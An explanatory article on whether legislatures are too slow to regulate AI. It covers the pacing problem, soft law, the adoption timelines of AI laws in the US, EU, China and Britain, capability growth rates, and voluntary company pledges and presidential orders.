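# Are democratic institutions too slow to govern rapidly advancing AI?

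## The claim that law cannot keep pace with technology, and the arguments against it

Elected legislatures make law slowly. A bill usually passes through committees, debates and votes, often in two chambers, and agencies may then need years to write detailed regulations. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems change within months. Many lawyers, political writers and technology executives therefore conclude that legislatures cannot govern AI on their own and must leave much of the work to companies, presidents, expert agencies, private auditors or new assemblies of citizens. Their critics reply that existing law already covers most of what people do with AI, or that the benefits of slow lawmaking outweigh its drawbacks.

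Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than law and regulation can respond. A governance gap is a period or area in which people use a technology that no suitable rule covers. Hard law means statutes and regulations that courts or agencies can enforce, while soft law means standards, codes and pledges that set expectations but that government cannot directly enforce.

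The complaint that law lags behind technology is older than computers. American railways grew from about 53,000 miles of track in 1870 to 150,000 in 1887, and Congress did not create a federal commission to regulate them until that year. The modern term, "the pacing problem", owes much to Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, who in 2011 edited a book with that subtitle on the "growing gap" between emerging technologies and legal oversight. Two years earlier, the business writer Larry Downes had stated the same idea as a general law that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps.

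Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, discuss the pacing problem alongside the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, a government can still change its course easily but does not know what the effects will be. Once the effects are plain, people and businesses depend on the technology and change is hard. The dilemma complicates the complaint about speed, because a parliament that learned to legislate in weeks would be acting when it knew least about the technology's effects.

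### Marchant's case for soft law

*"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) applies the argument to AI. Marchant argues that agencies regulate particular industries and particular dangers, chiefly to health, safety and the environment, while businesses use AI in almost every industry. No existing agency has powers over job losses from automation, biased algorithms or the possible dangers of a future superintelligence. A legislature could grant new powers, but AI develops faster than traditional regulators can follow, and its risks are so uncertain that early rules rest on guesswork. Competing governments also hesitate to burden a young industry. Marchant cites a 2018 House of Lords committee report in which witnesses warned that overly specific legislation could be almost out of date by the time Parliament enacted it.

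Marchant therefore expected no comprehensive regulation "for some time", unless a disaster provoked a drastic and poorly suited response. The European Union adopted its AI Act about five years later, in 2024. He argued that soft law would fill the gap in the meantime because little else could. A standards body or a group of companies can write a code quickly, revise it, try several versions at once and apply it across borders, without waiting for a statute to authorize it.

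Marchant calls soft law a "second best" solution and lists its faults himself. Only responsible companies comply, and vague wording makes compliance hard to measure. Some firms use a code to look as if they are dealing with a problem, and soft law reassures the public less than regulation would. He proposes enforcing it indirectly. Insurers can refuse cover to firms that ignore a standard, and research funders can refuse grants. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks the promise. A court in an injury case can take a voluntary standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The remedies involving the commission and the courts depend on hard law, because they use enforceable rules against deception and carelessness that legislators and judges had already made.

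Two years later, in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant reported that he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez had collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and tested each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. The more effective ones had credible indirect enforcement and a reputation for legitimacy. His model was stem cell research, where leading journals refuse papers from scientists who cannot show that they followed the agreed standards. He conceded that AI is a harder case, because companies readily follow guidelines that make their products work together but have less reason to follow guidelines that cut their profits. The tone was more confident in Marchant and Gutierrez's *Soft Law 2.0* (2023), whose subtitle promises an "agile and effective"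 approach, whereas the 2019 paper had presented soft law as a second best.

Marchant still wants legislatures to pursue hard law for the parts of the problem that allow it, and he expects some codes to become regulation once people have experience with them. His argument concerns what to do before hard law is in place, and it weakens the longer that period lasts.

### Other conclusions from the same premise

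Adam Thierer, a libertarian American policy analyst, accepts that law trails technology but is far less troubled by it. In an essay for The Bridge (2018), he attributed the gap to "combinatorial innovation", in which inventors build each new capability on earlier ones and steadily cheaper computing power speeds up the process. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (Thierer, 2018) drew on his work with Ryan Hagemann and Jennifer Skees, which recommends soft law, as Marchant does. The two differ on the default rule, and Thierer's is "permissionless innovation". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) summarises this as letting people build and sell new things without asking first, and restricting them only on clear evidence of harm. On this view, a slow legislature leaves useful room for experiment.

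Still, some libertarians want Congress to act. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute just after the November midterm elections, Juan Londono (2026) calls for a light-touch federal statute.

A very different group writes for *Noema*, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. Its editor-in-chief, Nathan Gardels, co-founded the institute. His own argument is mostly about lost common ground. In spring 2024, his *Belgium Leads The Way On Democratic Innovation* blamed the paralysis of Western democracies on digital media that have broken up the shared public square. He recommended citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot study a question, discuss it and make recommendations, and gave the example of a Belgian panel of 60 people on AI. Elsewhere he writes that technological revolutions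 begin with a liberating breakthrough, followed by a reaction against abuses in a field that has no rules, and then a new governing order. On that account, a governance gap is a normal middle stage. In the more urgent *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, he argues that the public, whose information feeds the algorithms, must have a say in how companies use them.

The blunt statement about speed in that last essay is Gardels quoting Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore writes that "no government is moving fast enough, or has the will or standing" to bring about democratically written rules for AI on its own, and she wants the AI companies' own platforms to carry a worldwide consultation. Other contributors lean the opposite way, such as Andrew Sorota, who in *Rescuing Democracy From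 The Quiet Rule Of AI* would accept slower decisions and occasional gridlock "as the price of freedom". *Noema*'s writers therefore differ on whether democracy is too slow, but they mostly agree that voting every few years gives citizens too small a part. That complaint is about participation and would apply even if parliaments acted quickly.

Participation also has critics. In *AI and Democratic Publics*, Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han grant that deliberation matters but think that assemblies chosen by lot capture only one part of a working democracy. Farrell is blunter in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, where he argues that many people in AI would prefer a democracy without politics.

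### Whether law is behind at all

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has spent two decades questioning the idea that law and technology are in a race. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses (2003) wrote that people who complain that law fails to "keep up" rarely define what keeping up would mean, and that most inventions require no change in the law, since murder with a new device, for example, is still murder. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) objected that the race metaphor treats "law" and "technology" as two objects at measurable points along one track. She agreed that new technology often causes legal problems, and sorted those problems into four kinds.

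Sometimes a new activity needs a special law to ban, limit or encourage it. Sometimes nobody knows how an existing rule applies. In 1955 an English court had to decide whether a contract accepted by telex followed the rule for telephone calls or the rule for letters, and it applied the telephone rule. Sometimes a rule covers too much or too little. Australia's parliament amended its copyright statute in 1984 so that "literary work" would include computer programs. And sometimes the reason behind a rule disappears. Landowners once owned the air above their fields without limit, which caused no problems until people began to fly over them. As early as 1815 a judge worried that a balloonist would be trespassing on every field along the route.

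Her list makes the claim about AI testable, because each kind of trouble has a different remedy. Courts can and must settle uncertainty, since a judge cannot decline a case on the ground that the law is unclear. A rule that covers too little may need only a one-line amendment. MIT Technology Review's *Laws and Ethics Can't Keep Pace with Technology* gave an example in 2014, when American law forbade lenders to discriminate by race but a lender could still reject applicants because their Facebook friends had bad payment records. The remedy depends entirely on the legislature only when a special law is needed. Marchant's example of nanotechnology, which still had no American statute of its own after 15 years of discussion, is therefore a failure only if the general law on chemicals, products and workplaces left some real harm uncovered.

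Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, goes further and argues that general legal doctrine seldom needs new rules. A person whom a chatbot falsely describes as a criminal can already sue for defamation, he argues, because liability depends on careless publication and never required a human author. In 1983, for example, a Georgia court accepted a libel claim over a misprinted slogan in a telephone directory. Negligence and product-liability law similarly cover most accidents with self-driving cars. Dickinson thinks the pacing problem is severe for statutes and agency rules, and calls its effect on fields like AI "catastrophic". He concludes that lawmakers should write few rules for particular technologies and let judges apply broad standards such as reasonable care.

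Dickinson's history of the lift, or elevator, illustrates the danger. Legislatures answered public fear of early lifts with detailed laws on ropes, brakes and operators, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. But an odd clause in a safety statute does not show that the statute saved no lives. Showing that would require accident figures from places with and without it. Dickinson also admits that AI will strain the old doctrines, for instance when a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist and nobody can trace the error to a particular design choice. Lawsuits also mostly follow injuries and give no official the power to inspect a model before its release, which matters a good deal if the feared harm is too large for anyone to compensate.

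Dickinson sees existing law as durable, but the American technology-policy writers Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the United States has built up "regulatory debt". They adapt the term from programmers' "technical debt", in which quick patches make every later change harder. Regulatory debt builds up when a government handles new technologies with laws written for other purposes and industries. They argue that because Congress never dealt with the data brokers, app stores and cloud services on which AI companies now depend, a statute aimed only at frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, would leave many of the problems unsolved. They want Congress to create an expert agency with rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

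Both articles describe applying old law to new products, but they disagree about whether this practice gets better or worse with repetition. Dickinson's view implies that judges' rulings on AI will converge into clear doctrine, while Ramzanali and Lenhart's implies that the rulings and executive orders will contradict one another more as they accumulate.

### The defence of slow lawmaking

Slow lawmaking gives legislators time to watch a practice before they fix rules for it, which is a better defence of slowness than saying that haste is bad. The historian Will Durant wrote in 1944 that law trails moral development because experience has taught people to test new ways before "congealing them into law". The economist Donald Boudreaux, who quotes Durant on the blog Café Hayek (DBx 2022), applies the line to law that grows out of custom and court decisions, and complains that legislatures act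 too fast, usually in reaction to the news. Preeta Bansal, a former White House general counsel, told MIT Technology Review that the lag is necessary because law at its best is "codified ethics". People have to reach some agreement about right and wrong before anyone can write it down.

Winning consent to a law also takes time. HennyGe Wichers argues in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that some values, such as liberty and security, conflict permanently, so no procedure will produce an answer that suits everybody. Second chambers, judicial review and the rights of an opposition slow decisions, but they also let the losing side object and try again. A group that has been heard has more reason to obey a law it dislikes.

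Legislative mistakes can also do lasting harm. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to target hackers, and in 1996 extended it to cover practically every computer on the internet. As Dickinson recounts, prosecutors and employers could then treat an employee's breach of office computer policy as a federal offence, and the Supreme Court did not rule out that reading until 2021. This history supports careful drafting, but it also counts against slowness, because the institutions that take years to write a law took 25 years to correct this one, and the courts, which Dickinson prefers, were among the slow ones.

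Finally, statutes are stable, so companies and citizens can plan around them. Ramzanali and Lenhart contrast this stability with the Trump administration's June 2026 restrictions on new AI models, which officials lifted within weeks, after informal negotiations.

These arguments defend the time legislators spend on scrutiny and persuasion, but not the delay when a bill stalls because nobody on the committee understands it. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and defunded in 1995. As a result, members now often rely on lobbyists, the executive branch and a small circle of more or less independent experts, according to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants the office rebuilt. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, also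 thinks Congress is unprepared and proposes a bipartisan commission like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 2001. If they are right, part of the delay comes from decisions about staff and budgets that Congress could reverse.

### From slow law to weaker legislatures

The slowness of law is a reason for legislatures to cede ground only if, among other things, existing law fails to cover the harm. Court records can help show whether it does. The gap is real if judges dismiss injured people's claims because no doctrine fits, or if agencies turn complaints away because they lack authority. It is smaller than it looks if courts decide the cases under ordinary negligence, fraud and discrimination law.

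The argument also depends on waiting being more harmful than a mistaken law. Useful evidence would be a dated list of harms that occurred between the first clear warning and the first rule, compared with a list of hurried AI laws that legislators later had to delay, amend or repeal. For the worst dangers, no one can list the harms in advance, so people who fear a catastrophe have to rely on forecasts and near misses, and they face the Collingridge dilemma in full.

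The claim also assumes that the slowness cannot be fixed. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that American states have acted on frontier AI faster than Congress, and if elected bodies differ that much, the cause lies partly in the particular body. A legislature can also gain speed while keeping its authority by letting an agency write and adjust binding rules within limits set by statute. Dickinson objects that agencies have become slow too, because they now write each rule with future lawsuits in mind. Comparing how long an agency and the legislature that created it each take to revise an AI rule would show whether delegation is faster.

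If soft law is to do the work of legislation, it must do it adequately, and the date of a pledge shows only that it was made quickly. Better evidence would be a company keeping a promise against its own interests when nobody could force it to. By Marchant's own count, two in three programmes lack any public check, so the burden of proof falls on the advocates of soft law.

The substitutes for legislation may also need legislation to work. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-run regulator for AI modeled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart answer that FINRA functions only because it enforces nearly a century of federal securities law under the supervision of a government agency. An industry that had disciplined its own most powerful members without a statute behind it would refute them. If none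 exists, a legislature that steps back weakens the bodies meant to replace it.

Authority is harder to settle with evidence. Landemore would start with the companies because they can reach a billion people quickly, but concedes that a document they produced in this way would have limited legitimacy. Surveys can show whom the public trusts to make the rules, but a trusted company would still lack the mandate that voters give a legislature in elections and can withdraw.

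## How long AI laws have taken in the United States, Europe, China and Britain

The table below shows the number of months from each law's formal proposal to its adoption, and then to its first binding duty. The figures are differences between calendar months, so each can be off by a few weeks.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | First binding | Months to adoption | Months to first duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
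| EU AI Act | Apr 2021 | May 2024 | Feb 2025 | 37 | 46 |
| EU Regulation 2026/1744 (delays and amends the AI Act) | Nov 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 | 7 | 8 |
| US Take It Down Act | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2025 | 11 | 11 |
| California SB 53 | Jan 2025 | Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 | 8 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | 9 | 22 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | Jan 2027 | at most 18 | at most 24 |
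| China's interim measures on generative AI | Apr 2023 | July 2023 | Aug 2023 | 3 | 4 |
| US federal statute on frontier AI | Senate forums from Sept 2023 | none by Dec 2026 | none | over 39 | – |
| British AI bill | announced July 2024 | none by Dec 2026 | none | over 29 | – |

Some of these figures depend heavily on the starting date. State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 53 in January 2025, but he had introduced a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. California took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to impose binding requirements.

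### Congress and the states

Congress began work on AI early, with nine closed "insight forums" that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held between September and December 2023 with technology executives, researchers, unions and civil-rights groups. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that left the drafting of bills to the committees. In December 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats made 89 recommendations. Two years later Congress still had not passed a general law on frontier AI, although members had introduced several bills.

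Congress moved faster on a narrower subject. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, and the Senate passed it that December without objection. The bill lapsed when the session ended in January 2025 without a House vote, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it. The House passed the new version 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Platforms had another year to set up their removal systems.

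Procedure therefore delayed the Take It Down Act by about five months. The frontier bills faced the same committees and two chambers, but years of discussion produced no statute. Procedure matters for those bills mainly because it gives opponents ways to stop them, since the Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 votes to end a debate. Civil-liberties groups also saw a risk in speed, warning that platforms facing the Take It Down Act's 48-hour limit would take down lawful material without checking it.

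Much of the disagreement over frontier AI concerns pre-emption, meaning national rules that override state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House voted, in a budget bill, to stop states enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. A president cannot repeal a state statute, however. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January.

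*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires annual independent audits starting in 2028.

Lobbying did more to weaken these laws than to delay them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have let California's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. In New York, legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Meanwhile, technology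 investors and executives had put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a campaign group that wanted one national rule and worked to defeat the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, in a race for Congress. In Congress itself, the effect of lobbying is harder to separate from sincere disagreement, because many members who oppose state laws believe that 50 sets of rules would damage the industry.

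### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted uses of AI by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its negotiating position. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, describes how the Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the chapter's binding duties with codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a compromise within weeks, and the Council gave its final approval in May 2024.

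If the EU had finished in 18 months, it would have adopted the Act in October 2022 with no rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT, which was released a month later. Because the negotiation took longer, legislators could address such models in the original law. This was luck, but defenders of slow lawmaking expect delay to bring such luck occasionally.

The EU's AI Act took effect in stages. Eight prohibitions, on practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, applied from February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Developers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

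On that day companies were also supposed to start meeting the rules for most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The law presumes that a company complies with those rules if it follows an official European standard. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and published the first standard in October 2026. That one standard took 41 months, four months longer than legislators took to agree on the whole Act.

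This counts against Marchant's argument that standards bodies can act quickly where legislatures cannot. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because European standards carry legal weight, so the companies that help write them have more reason to fight over the details than they would with a voluntary code.

The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025 because the standards were missing. It wanted the new start date to depend on when they were ready, but the legislators set fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU separated the AI proposal from a larger package on digital law and fast-tracked it to beat the August deadline. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reported on 16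 June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's adoption on 29 June. Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old rules would have applied. The rules now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

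The institutions that spent 37 months on the AI Act took about seven months to postpone part of it. The amending law was much shorter, and everyone involved knew what would happen on 2 August if they failed to agree. Most of the affected companies also wanted the extra time. Still, legislators used the same law to add a ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or undress real people in photographs. The prohibition followed a scandal in January 2026 over sexualised images that users had made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and it took effect on 2 December. As with the Take It Down Act, almost nobody in politics wanted to defend what was being banned.

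The delay has critics on both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time", with changes "more cosmetic than real". People who consider those requirements necessary object that the rules for hiring and credit software will first apply 80 months after the Commission proposed them. The gap in the meantime is only partial, because European data-protection and discrimination law already cover many hiring and credit decisions.

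### China and Britain

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. It issued the final version in July with six other government bodies, and the rules took effect on 15 August. The consultation led to changes in what the rules required of companies and what they covered. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, but the final text requires companies to take effective measures to improve its accuracy and exempts research that they do not offer to the public.

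No elected body voted on the measures, no opposition party could delay them, and no independent court could strike them down. The measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that might undermine state power. Services able to influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. Because these clauses restrict what citizens may read and write, a Western parliament would probably have spent most of its time on them, time that China saved by excluding the people who would have objected.

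The measures are also agency rules, so a closer comparison to the AI Act would be a statute passed by the National People's Congress, China's legislature. In 2023 the government put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plan, but by December 2026 China still did not have one. It has continued to make rules on single topics. The regulator drafted requirements to label AI-generated content in September 2024, and they took effect a year later. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added a general article on AI from January 2026. China's speed is therefore an argument for delegating to agencies, which democracies can also do. They would normally add judicial review and a longer consultation, which would take some months more.

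Britain chose not to legislate at first. In a March 2023 white paper, the government told existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and medicines, to apply five general principles to AI within their own fields. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, then repeatedly postponed the bill. In December 2026 Business Quarter reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles to come first. Parliament can pass an urgent bill within days when the government wants it to, so ministers' choices explain this delay better than parliamentary procedure does.

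### What an eighteen-month delay means

The number of months matters only in relation to how fast the technology changes. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, a delay of *L* months lets it grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models, publishes the measure that people quote most often in this argument. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months, possibly falling to four in 2024. METR's latest figure, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is about 3.6 months. For a law that takes 18 months:

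| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.6 | about 6 times |
| 4 months | 4.5 | about 23 times |
| 3.6 months | 5 | 32 times |

At the latest rate, the measure would grow about tenfold in the 12 months that SB 53 took, and would more than double in the four months that China's interim measures took. No legislature that holds any real debate could pass a law before the measure doubled.

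The 32-fold growth is in the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish in minutes. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

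The estimates are also uncertain, especially for the newest models. METR warned in 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) noted that people had timed only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. That is reassuring about the trend, but even a 10% change in a 3.6-month doubling time, in either direction, gives growth of anywhere from about 23 to 47 times over 18 months.

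Equal multiples of an AI system's time horizon do not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons are also shorter in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those in the companies' data.

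Even with a perfect measurement, we would know little about how badly a given law fits. A ban on using AI to undress people in photographs fits a model with a ten-hour horizon as well as one with a ten-minute horizon. The calculation matters most for rules that contain a technical number.

### Why some rules go out of date faster

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25. Both laws use computing as a proxy for dangerous capability, but engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations when a legislator drafts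 the bill would need about a fifth as many 18 months later, and a new model with that capability would fall well below California's threshold.

A duty to report incidents does not depend on that relationship. If a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured, the developer must report it, no matter how it trained the model. The legislature does not have to predict how the accident will happen. AEI similarly argues that lawmakers should begin with transparency rules because AI moves too quickly for detailed requirements to keep up.

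Parts of a reporting duty still become outdated. California uses the computing threshold to define which companies must report, so an outdated number would eventually let some dangerous developers escape the duty. A list of reportable incidents can also miss a new kind of harm, and a report arrives only after something has gone wrong. The EU lets the Commission update its threshold without a new statute. California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

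### The deadlines that AI companies set

On 31 October 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months and warned that the chance to prevent risks was closing fast. It asked for simple rules that would require companies to publish their safety policies and give them incentives to follow those policies. The deadline fell at the end of April 2026. By then California had a law in force that was close to what Anthropic had asked for, and Anthropic had endorsed it. New York had signed a law that did not yet apply. The EU had adopted its AI Act before Anthropic made its appeal, but could not yet fine model developers under it. Congress had passed no such law.

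One American state met the deadline, and the federal government missed it. It is harder to establish whether missing it did harm. Anthropic was writing about the chance to prevent a disaster, and although no disaster had happened by May 2026, that does not show that the chance remained. The company also had an interest in the outcome, because it already published the kind of safety policy it wanted the law to require of its competitors.

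By late 2026 some of the requests had changed. The Next Web reported on 30 November that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and to require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. They proposed measuring this by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies could replace a flawed measure by agreement faster than legislators could by statute, but they would be choosing the measure used to limit their own models.

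## What happened when companies, presidents and agencies acted instead of legislatures

Companies, presidents and government agencies have produced rules for frontier AI sooner than Congress. To replace legislation, those rules would also have to survive a change of president or business strategy and bind companies that would rather ignore them.

### Voluntary pledges

The Biden White House obtained its first AI pledges in July 2023, less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Seven companies signed that month, and nine more had joined by the following summer. They promised, among other things, to test their models for safety before release and to protect the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish plans for handling severe risks.

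In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies on the eight commitments, using what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with a low score may still have kept its pledge, since companies with good security have reasons not to describe it, but outsiders can judge only by what companies disclose.

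The Seoul promise was easier to check because it required companies to publish a plan. By March 2025, there were 20 signatories, and METR had counted 12 published plans. It was harder to settle whether companies followed their plans. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google denied this, and nobody had the authority to rule on the dispute.

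These pledges are typical of soft law. About 90% of the programmes that Marchant and Gutierrez collected date from 2017 to 2019, the last three years they covered, so soft law arrived quickly. Governments wrote 36% of them, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. About a third have a public enforcement mechanism, and even that count is generous because it includes programmes that rely on committees and internal procedures.

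The newest pledge is the accord that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. Its main promises are that each company will set up internal controls, hire an external auditor to check them, and have a committee of its board read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted the text, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

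The accord has no penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other. It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting, but nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

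A company could therefore meet every deadline and still show its auditor very little. Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations had raised this objection to voluntary transparency in general. They wrote to the Senate that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). The accord's own signatories wrote that it might make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law.

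### Presidential orders

A president can compel companies, but only with powers that Congress has already granted. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and share safety test results. It set the reporting threshold at 10^26 computing operations, a figure California later wrote into SB 53. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports routine, but never completed it. The order lasted less than 15 months. Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts, but California's threshold is still in force.

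Trump's own testing order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. Officials first planned to ask for 90 days of access to new models. Trump postponed that version in May and on 2 June signed one with a 30-day limit, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that Trump could not lawfully have created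 a licensing system anyway without an existing or new statute.

The review has not stayed voluntary in practice, at least for the leading companies. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June after a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). OpenAI got approval for a broad launch about a week later.

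The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the programme is "voluntary" in name only. That think tank is liberal and generally hostile to Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same view in June.

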